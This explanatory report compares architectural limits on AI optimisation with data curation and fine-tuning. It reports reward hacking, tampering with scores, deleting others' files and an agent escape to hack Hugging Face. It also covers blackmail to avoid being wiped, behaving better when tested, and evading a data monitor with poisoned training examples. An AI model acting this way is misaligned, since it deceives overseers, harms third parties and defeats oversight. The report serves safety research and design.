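# Constraining what an AI system can optimise, as an alternative to data curation and fine-tuning

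## Where a designer can limit what a system optimises

Designers can constrain what an AI system optimises by building limits into its objective, its decision rule or the software around the model. Data curation and fine-tuning, which are more familiar, instead shape the model's own dispositions. Data curation means choosing, filtering or writing the examples a model learns from. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). All three approaches address the concern that a system pursuing a flawed goal hard enough can do unintended harm. A built-in limit restricts how hard the system can pursue the goal, how far ahead, through which effects and with which actions.

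### Objectives, proxies and policies

A system optimises by searching among options for one that makes some quantity, called the objective, large. Designers can seldom measure what they want, so they use a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for it. For example, they may use customer ratings as a proxy for good service, or passed tests for working code. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way the designer would reject.

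*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards), describes a model rewarded both for correct answers and for putting its answers in a box. If the problems are too hard, the model can earn only the formatting reward. That reward rises to its maximum while accuracy stays near zero, and the model confidently gives wrong answers in the correct format.

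A system's policy gives each available action a probability in each situation. Training shapes the policy, and *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) describes what each stage of training optimises. Pretraining improves how well the system predicts the next piece of text. Supervised fine-tuning improves how well it imitates chosen demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises a score derived from people's judgments, though for code or mathematics the score can come from tests instead.

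A finished model need not optimise the reward used to train it. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay Vladimir Mikulik adapted from a 2019 talk, gives the example of a bottle cap, which people have heavily optimised for a purpose but which optimises nothing itself. Training uses the reward between actions to adjust the policy, but the trained policy does not use the reward to choose actions. Mikulik imagines an agent that earns reward for reaching the exit of a maze, where the exit door is always red. Its designers then freeze the policy and move it to mazes with blue doors and red objects. It might still find the doors, or it might walk into walls. It might also head competently for the red objects, because going to doors and going to red things earned the same reward in training.

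*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) rejects this separation. It argues that RLHF forces all values onto one scale and that the resulting system keeps maximising in deployment because its architecture requires it. The claim about deployment misdescribes the computation of an ordinary chatbot, which samples each word from fixed probabilities without calculating any reward. But the paper is right that a model that samples may avoid a bad action by chance, and that nothing in the sampling makes it stop because the action is forbidden. A designer who wants a prohibition therefore has to add it separately.

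A deployed model's weights may also stay fixed only briefly. *Real time RL for Composer*, from the AI coding company Cursor, describes retraining a deployed model on users' interactions, with a new version every five hours. In a product like this, users' reactions keep feeding into training after launch, so it still matters which reactions are rewarded.

### A chatbot with one bad reply

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot. At one point in a conversation, the model has 1,000 possible replies, all equally likely. A second model scores each reply by predicting how long the user will keep talking. The company chose this as a proxy for satisfaction because time is easy to measure and it assumed that satisfied customers talk longer. The highest-scoring reply is manipulative. It hints at an unnamed problem with the user's account just as they are about to leave.

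Without the scorer, the model sends the manipulative reply one time in a thousand. A maximiser, a system that always takes the top-scoring option, sends it every time, even if it leads by only one predicted second and however good the other 999 replies are. A scorer with one bad blind spot and a rule that takes the maximum are enough to cause this, even if the system has no wish to manipulate anybody.

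Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, built something close to this. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a scorer on signs of engagement from the app's conversations. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything back. The system drew several candidate replies from the chatbot and sent the one with the highest score, without changing the chatbot's weights. In live comparisons on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations were up to 70% longer. This was the engagement the team wanted, but conversation length doesn't show whether users kept talking because the replies were charming or because they were coercive.

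Some companion apps do use coercive messages to keep users from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited popular apps, including Chai, by having a language model play the user and say goodbye. They report manipulative tactics in 37% of 1,200 farewells, such as inducing guilt or hinting that there was more to tell. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. They also made people more inclined to quit the app, so optimising engagement can hurt even the company that chose it as a proxy.

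The audit does not establish whether optimisation produced these messages, since a developer's instructions could produce the same ones. Users do notice the pressure to keep talking. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews in which participants described companions that ended every turn with another question.

### Five places to intervene

The support company could act in any of these places:

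1. The training data. It could remove transcripts in which human agents stall a customer who wants to leave.
2. The weights, through fine-tuning. Reviewers could flag stalling replies, and further training could make them rarer.
3. The structure of the training objective. The company could stop giving credit for anything the user does after the reply, so that a longer conversation earns nothing.
4. The decision rule at deployment. It could leave the weights alone and pick at random among the 100 best-scoring replies, instead of always taking the top one.
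5. The surrounding system. It could add a gate, a component outside the model that allows or blocks a reply before the user sees it, or end every session after twenty messages.

Here, an architectural constraint is a limit set by the structure of the objective, the decision rule or the surrounding system. The term excludes changes to the data and fine-tuning towards approved examples. Engineers often use "architectural" to refer to the layout of a neural network, and *Agency and Architectural Limits* applies it to RLHF itself. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, uses it for a layer that determines which objectives a system may optimise before any learning from preferences begins. That layer would be an architectural constraint in this report's sense, but so far it is a conceptual proposal without experiments.

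It matters to distinguish these places because a flawed proxy can cause harm through more than one of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three routes: changing the weights, selecting among outputs, and rewriting the prompt (the standing instructions a model receives). All three can exploit the same mistake in a scorer. In one production system, an automated prompt rewrite raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judging model scored higher. The system's precision at finding actual defects did not change. Freezing the weights would not have prevented this, because the rewrite left them unchanged.

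Designers can also adapt a system by changing its decision rule. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) freezes trained policies for simulated locomotion and adapts only the deployed policy to a new goal, while keeping it close to the frozen one. Chai Research changed the decision rule to optimise a proxy harder, but changing it can also keep a system near behaviour that its designers already trust.

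The surrounding system matters more once a model can take actions as well as produce text. *CoHARL* (2026) writes an AI agent's expected reward as a function of the model's weights and its "harness", the executable code that connects the model to its task. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) draws the practical consequence that training influences how a model behaves, while the tool interface and its access policy determine which of that behaviour can affect the world. A prompt is also part of the surrounding system, but a line in it such as "do not manipulate users" is not a constraint in the sense used here, because whether it has any effect depends on the weights.

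Developers usually intervene at more than one stage. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes them combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one failure does less damage. An architectural constraint is an alternative to data curation and fine-tuning in that it works by a different mechanism, but a company can use it alongside them.

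### Designs that still train the model

Some designs combine fine-tuning with a structural limit on what the system optimises. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action receives credit for rewards that arrive later, so training can reinforce a harmless-looking first step because it rigs a later one. Under MONA, an action receives credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The overseer gives this approval without waiting for the outcome, based on a forecast of how useful the action will be.

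MONA can use the same tasks as ordinary reinforcement learning, and it does not require anyone to recognise the bad behaviour. It changes which consequences of an action count towards the reward, which makes it an architectural constraint even though its effects end up in the weights.

A useful test is whether the design still changes what the system gains by acting in a certain way when the tasks and demonstrations are held fixed. Dropping conversation length from the chatbot's reward passes this test. A penalty on replies that reviewers have flagged is harder to classify, because it also changes the reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this kind of repair "patching", and it works only where the overseer can detect the problem. Because it depends on which replies someone recognised as bad, it belongs with fine-tuning.

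The test does not give a perfectly clean boundary. In reinforcement learning, the designer may directly change only what earns credit, but this soon changes the model's attempts, which it also learns from.

### How strong a limit can be

Architectural constraints differ in what they guarantee. Some hold whatever the model's weights are. In Wahi's example, an agent that has no access to the stored answers during an evaluation cannot copy them, whether its behaviour came from training, selection or a prompt. The twenty-message cap on the support chatbot also holds regardless of the weights, because no reply, however manipulative, can extend the conversation past twenty messages.

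The drawback of a hard limit is that it is narrow, so the user may still receive the manipulative reply as message nineteen. Wahi makes a similar point about automatic format checks, which can show that the format is wrong but provide little evidence that the content is right. A hard limit also works only if its code is correct and nothing can bypass it.

Other designs remove an incentive without ruling out the behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA "just removes the incentive from RL" and does not guarantee that the policy will avoid multi-step reward hacks. If the support company stops rewarding conversation length, training no longer makes the manipulative reply more frequent than its initial one in a thousand, nor does it reduce that rate. The model might have picked up the habit from pretraining text, or from a character its developers tried to instil. More generally, Mallen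 and Shlegeris argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) that training selects for behaviour, and that quite different motivations can produce the same well-rewarded behaviour. Knowing which incentives a designer removed is therefore not enough to determine what the model will pursue once deployed.

A limit can also be a bound on probability that holds only under stated assumptions. If a manipulative reply scores highest, picking at random among the 100 best-scoring replies, rather than always picking the top one, cuts the chance of choosing it from 100% to 1%. That figure assumes that only one reply is manipulative. If 50 of the top 100 were, the user would be manipulated half the time.

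Wahi states a more general bound, on averages. Call the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward the gap. Suppose the proxy's error on any single output always lies in a range of width M. Then a move from the original policy to a new one changes the gap by at most

M × √(d/2),

where d is the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, averaged over inputs and given in nats. If both rewards run from 0 to 1, M is at most 2. A policy that departs by 0.02 nats can then add no more than 0.2 to the gap. The maximising chatbot departs by ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats, for which the formula gives 3.7. That is useless, because on this scale the gap cannot change by more than 2 anyway. And where the bound does bite, it limits only the additional error. It leaves the original policy's mistakes in place and does not promise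 better service.

Zhou and colleagues apply the same caution in defining when a single score is good enough to optimise. The resulting policy must have no more than a given probability of breaking active constraints in the situations expected in deployment, and they set a separate allowance for stress conditions. A failure rate measured on routine billing questions is evidence only about those questions, so the company would have to measure again for callers who are lonely or desperate.

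## The harmful kinds of optimisation, and why more capability makes them worse

The support chatbot's manipulative reply is one of several harms that optimising a flawed proxy can cause. The harms differ in what the system does to raise its score, and a constraint that blocks one may not block the others.

### Six kinds of harm

Single-step reward hacking takes only one action. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

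Multi-step reward hacking combines several actions, and the early ones may earn no reward on their own. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, which was asked to build and evaluate a small machine-learning model. The agent read the script that checks submissions, which was harmless in itself, and worked out that the script never opens the finished model. It then exploited this by submitting plausible but made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file.

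A system can also tamper with the records or sensors used to calculate its score. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win against a chess engine it could not beat. The model edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly.

Steering users means changing what people want or do so that the objective becomes easier to meet. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Those users would be as satisfied as if they had received good directions to their original destinations.

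Damaging side effects fall on things the objective leaves out. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and that team's loss did not improve the agent's score.

An agent gains power when it acquires access, resources or control that nobody granted it. Resisting shutdown is closely related, because an agent that has stopped running cannot finish its task. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

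These categories overlap. The Hugging Face break-in was also a multi-step reward hack, and Gray Swan counts the deleted file as reward hacking. Researchers also define reward hacking differently, which affects the rates they report. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only behaviour that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Thaman also counts runs that end with a correct answer, such as one in which o3 copied the solution from a grader's file instead of searching a 50 MB log.

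### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains four mechanisms behind it, using a classification by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

The regressional form comes from noise. Height goes with basketball ability, but a coach who picks players by height alone will get a worse team than the general trend suggests, because the correlation is imperfect. Similarly, the chatbot's top-scoring reply probably scored so high partly because of a mistake in the scorer. With ordinary noise, this mostly means that the result is less good than its score suggests. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a proxy as the goal plus an error, and find only a very weak effect when the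 errors follow a normal distribution. But if huge errors are more common than in a normal distribution, and more common than hugely good results, then among the top proxy scores a higher score can go with a worse result.

One way more capability makes a flawed proxy more dangerous is by letting a system compare more replies. Suppose the proxy scores one reply in 10,000 far too highly. A system that compares ten replies has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a reply, while one that compares 100,000 will almost certainly find one and choose it.

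In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated for a reason that no longer holds when someone changes the proxy directly. People carry umbrellas when rain is likely, but carrying one does not make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a scorer learns to reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Steering users is another example. Satisfied travellers usually had good directions, but changing where they want to go raises satisfaction without improving the directions.

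The extremal form appears when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. For most movements of a robot arm, a high bottom face means the block has been lifted, but flipping the block falls outside that range because it raises the bottom face without lifting the block. Many side effects are similar. Freeing a little storage removes junk, but freeing a lot removes files that people need. Multi-step hacks are often extremal too, because a system has to search through combinations of actions to find them.

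In the adversarial form, an agent manipulates the proxy. Editing the chessboard is a clear case. Another is seizing control of whatever issues the reward, which Demski and Garrabrant expect of a capable agent whose only goal is reward. They are unsure whether to call such takeovers extremal, causal or a fifth form, so the harms and mechanisms do not correspond exactly. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial manipulation in their 2022 experiments because the models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

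Demski and Garrabrant say that the four forms tend to appear in order as optimisation increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A test on a weak system can therefore miss the worst ones. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that, in training, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

### How often current agents do this

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, small grid puzzles designed in 2017 to test safety. The model receives the grid as text and chooses a move. The relevant puzzles each have a visible reward and a hidden one that measures what the designer wanted. The prompt doesn't mention the goal, the rewards or the safety rules. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

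In one puzzle, taking a shortcut lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present. All four models tended to take the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 visible points and 13.4 hidden points. In another puzzle, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all appear watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 visible points and 3.4 hidden points on that one.

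The boat-race puzzle gives points for crossing arrow tiles, but the designer wants laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off one tile and scored only 9.4 visible points, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored 24.1. GPT-5-mini's loop was therefore a poor strategy even by the visible reward, although it looks like reward hacking. In the shutdown puzzle, by contrast, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's reasoning misidentified the interruption tile as an item to collect, although the model looked safe because it never resisted interruption.

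The training experiments are stronger evidence because they optimised the visible reward directly. Before training, small Qwen2.5 models scored near the bottom on both rewards. After reinforcement learning on the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored about 22 on the visible reward and about zero on the hidden one. On the supervisor puzzle, the 14-billion model did better than the smaller one on both rewards, but a gap of about 15 points remained between the two rewards. Çağatan and Zhao also tried assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the model to explore, giving it a longer memory and rewarding varied output, but none of these removed the problem.

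Thaman's benchmark is closer to office work, with tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had much less reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. When Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the shortcuts unchanged, the rate rose for every model. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and reached 1.2% for Opus 4.5.

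Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts such as hidden solution files in text games, so that software could detect each hack with certainty. Twelve models used these shortcuts in an average of 17.2% of runs. The models again hacked more in harder games, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but did not eliminate it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini hacked more than half of a set of synthetic tasks, even though doing so required causing serious harm and evading oversight.

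More capable models do not necessarily hack more often. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. Faisal reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs on difficult or impossible tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

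Some of this improvement may depend on models knowing they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in one environment, but in 7% when the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, but they make a low rate of shortcuts on a benchmark harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

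Better training can make a model reward hack less often, but greater capability widens the range of hacks it could carry out. A model that lacks the ability to break into another company's servers will not do so, however badly its developers chose the proxy, but a more capable model could.

### A theorem about highly capable agents

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a capable enough optimiser will cause a catastrophe under certain conditions. Their argument has three main premises:

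1. The objective is outcome-based. It scores what happens and ignores how the agent brought it about.
2. The proxy contains limited information about what the designer truly prefers. The designer fixes it before the agent learns about its environment.
3. The agent is highly capable. It knows how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. It optimises a proxy that counts outages and passed simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

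Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two values. The "contemporary value" is the best average result an agent can achieve without any information about its environment or the designer's preferences. The "primordial value" is the best average result when an agent knows its environment perfectly but optimises a goal that has nothing to do with those preferences. Marklund and colleagues take the primordial value to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value.

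Random behaviour is safe in this picture because doing serious damage takes skill. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over. A coding agent that acts at random would struggle to get a single change accepted into the grid's software. But a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Random behaviour is also safe partly by definition, since the threshold can never be above the contemporary value.

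The theorem gives the minimum information that a safe proxy must contain:

I ≥ (1/a) × D(T, B).

I is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the designer's true preferences. T is the safety threshold, and B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability B. The last quantity, a, measures how reachable outcomes are. In each possible environment, an outcome has a highest probability with which any policy could bring it about. Averaging that probability over the environments gives one number per outcome, and a is the largest of these numbers.

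The factor 1/a appears because the designer must choose the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each outcome has one chance in a thousand of being reachable, the proxy must list roughly a thousand safe outcomes so that a safe one ranks highest among those the agent can reach. With T = 0.5 and B = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so supplying them would take more than two billion comparisons.

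### Why less capability can be worth more

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent optimises it gently. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from P0, an even mix of the best policies available without any information. It then chooses a new mix P that makes

λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P, P0)

as large as possible. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At zero the agent stays with P0, and as λ grows it approaches a maximiser.

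The same rule gives each of the support chatbot's 1,000 replies, scored between 0 and 1, a weight of e^(λ × score). At λ = 1, no reply can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, so the manipulative reply's probability stays below 0.3%, while higher-scoring replies in general become more common. At a very high λ, the chatbot sends the manipulative reply nearly every time.

The theorem shows that for any information budget above zero, some proxy and some positive λ do better than the contemporary value. It requires only that some of the starting policies can turn out to be truly better than others. The result is also above the catastrophe threshold, so this gives value as well as safety. However, the proof does not show how to find that proxy or the right λ, and the gain may be tiny.

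### How well the premises hold

Developers usually revise a system's objective over time. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can patch any particular failure after identifying it. They also suggest continual preference learning as a possible solution, though their theorem does not cover it. But a patch comes too late if the first failure is a catastrophe. If developers keep updating the objective from people's preferences, the agent can also raise its score by influencing those people, as in the traffic example.

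Current systems fall far short of exact maximisation. On the boat race, the trained gridworld agents got stuck at about 22 of the roughly 50 visible points available. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what happens with deployed models whose weights are fixed. The theorem describes a limit that systems may approach as they improve, but it gives no capability level at which catastrophe begins.

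The assumed difference in harm between acting at random and optimising an arbitrary goal doesn't always hold. Random behaviour is harmless for a robot that can't stand up, but an agent with permission to delete shared files could do harm by acting at random. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, and labels 622 as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking. The reports are unverified and a language model labelled them, but they suggest that agents can do moderate damage without being exceptionally competent.

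How much information is needed depends heavily on how close to worthless an arbitrary goal's results are. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes. For the formula to give one terabyte per outcome with T = 0.5, B would have to be about 1 divided by 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Nobody has measured B, and the less extreme value used in the calculation above gives 2.3 bits.

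The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic, because a person who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information needed would still be huge, but their argument assumes that all the outcomes in a group are equally reachable. A group such as "the grid runs normally" covers countless sequences of events, and the agent has to reach only one of them. If some safe group like this is nearly always reachable, a is close to one and the bound falls to a few bits.

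The proof is therefore better evidence that a catastrophe is possible in principle than that any particular system will cause one. It is still useful for design, because designers can change each premise. For example, they can choose an objective that doesn't score later outcomes, or a decision rule that stops short of maximising. The table pairs each harm with the constraints most directly aimed at it.

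| Harm | Constraint aimed at it | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step reward hacking | Picking at random among the best-scoring trusted actions, or limiting KL divergence from a trusted model | A rare action with an inflated score stays unlikely |
| Multi-step reward hacking | Rewarding each step for its immediate result and an overseer's approval | Later gains no longer reinforce the steps that set them up |
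| Tampering with measurement | Blocking access to the scorer, or giving approval before the outcome | The agent cannot reach the measurement, or gains nothing by changing its later readings |
| Steering users | Removing the effects of influence over users from the objective | Changing what users want or do earns nothing |
| Damaging side effects | A gate on destructive actions, or ranking the avoidance of damage above the task | The action never takes effect, or no gain on the task can make up for the damage |
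| Gaining power or resisting shutdown | Ranking acceptance of shutdown above the task, or training a predictor that real-world outcomes never reward | Resistance costs more than the task can repay, or training never rewards control over the world |

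## What data curation and fine-tuning achieve and where they fail

Data curation and fine-tuning have an advantage over the constraints in the table above because they can improve behaviour in situations the developers never thought of. A gate on file deletion stops only file deletions, whereas a model that has learned to respect other people's work might also leave their databases and passwords alone. The argument for training depends on good behaviour spreading in this way, and some of the best evidence that it can comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

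### Training that carried over

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of how AI agents act in fictional dilemmas. In one, the agent reads company emails and learns that an employee is having an affair and is about to have the agent wiped. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed him.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

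| Added training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the assistant resists the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

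The first attempt, training on transcripts that all showed an assistant resisting a temptation much like the ones in the test, did little. Most of the improvement came from adding the assistant's reasons. Another dataset showed the model advising users who faced dilemmas of their own. It worked as well as the largest dataset with about one twenty-eighth of the text, although it doesn't resemble the test much. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas similar to the test.

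The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one dilemma when the AI in it was not named Claude. The benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

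They attribute the original failure to a gap in the training data, which is encouraging for data curation because developers can fill such a gap with better data. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of the model using tools, so it didn't cover an agent acting on its own. Adding tool descriptions to the chat exercises made training somewhat more effective on the dilemmas, even though the model never needed the tools.

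Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, before the usual fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the targeted failures and largely preserved general capability. Anthropic adds that nobody tested whether these gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

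### Where it stops carrying over

Kutasov and colleagues report that after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the lookalike dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kinds of training. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The test was a proxy for good behaviour in general, and training on close copies of it improved the score much more than the behaviour. The training also made the test less informative.

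Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a gloomier account of alignment training at the same company. Jack Lindsey, whose team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A judgment in a statement of research priorities is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but the two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that the effects of training on some carefully made data carry over to three dilemmas and an audit, while those of training on the obvious kind of data hardly do. Lindsey also mentions misbehaviour outside simulations, including cyber exploits that Claude and other systems directed at real people and systems.

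Researchers keep finding new failures when they search for them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations with leading models from six developers. Anthropic's summary describes cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs. Because the researchers were looking for bad behaviour, these cases don't show how common it is.

Subtler failures can escape notice in ordinary use. Qureshi describes an example from the alignment researcher Owain Evans's research in the introduction to an interview with him. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI instead. Evans considers today's helpful chatbots a success for existing methods, but thinks these methods are far from reliable enough for more capable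 systems with more at stake.

Data curation and fine-tuning are particularly weak against reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in training environments that encourage it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not protect a model from emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, to behave badly in unrelated situations. Good documents may improve a model's starting point, but later training will still reinforce cheating if the reward favours it.

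### Harmful data that looks harmless

Developers also screen training data, often with another model, and remove examples that look likely to cause trouble. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defence by having a Claude model produce training examples that would misalign a small research model. The examples also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, which Claude could practise against. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

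The contest was deliberately one-sided. The author had rehearsed against the filter, which doesn't happen with an ordinary dataset, and the monitor is only one of several defences. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often harmful data slips through by accident. It does show that such data exists and that a capable model can find it. The obvious response, throwing out fiction, would also remove one of the things that improved Claude's behaviour in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments.

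That data was at least harmful by itself, so a developer could in principle have caught it by training a small model on it and testing the result. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes data that even this check misses, because it has little or no effect alone and becomes harmful only when someone adds clean data.

Clarke and colleagues' plainest demonstration involves a harmless trait, answering in German. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it wrote contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

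More training can't explain this. The same number of training steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, and training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data works by removing an ambiguity. In the first dataset, the name Michael and the number-list task always occur together, so training could link the German to either one. It mostly links the German to the task, which makes up most of each example. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never appears. Once the data also includes number lists without Michael and without any trace of the German-speaking source, only the name can account for the difference between the two sets of lists.

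They express this in a simple statistical model. The fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the name is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the name. Resistance to the name is much greater, so c is much larger than a.

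With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 without clean data and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated, q is zero and L stays at about 0.03 however much is added. The 0.76 is close to the measured 72%, but this doesn't test the formula, because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration. The formula also fails to explain one of their results, in which a different model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

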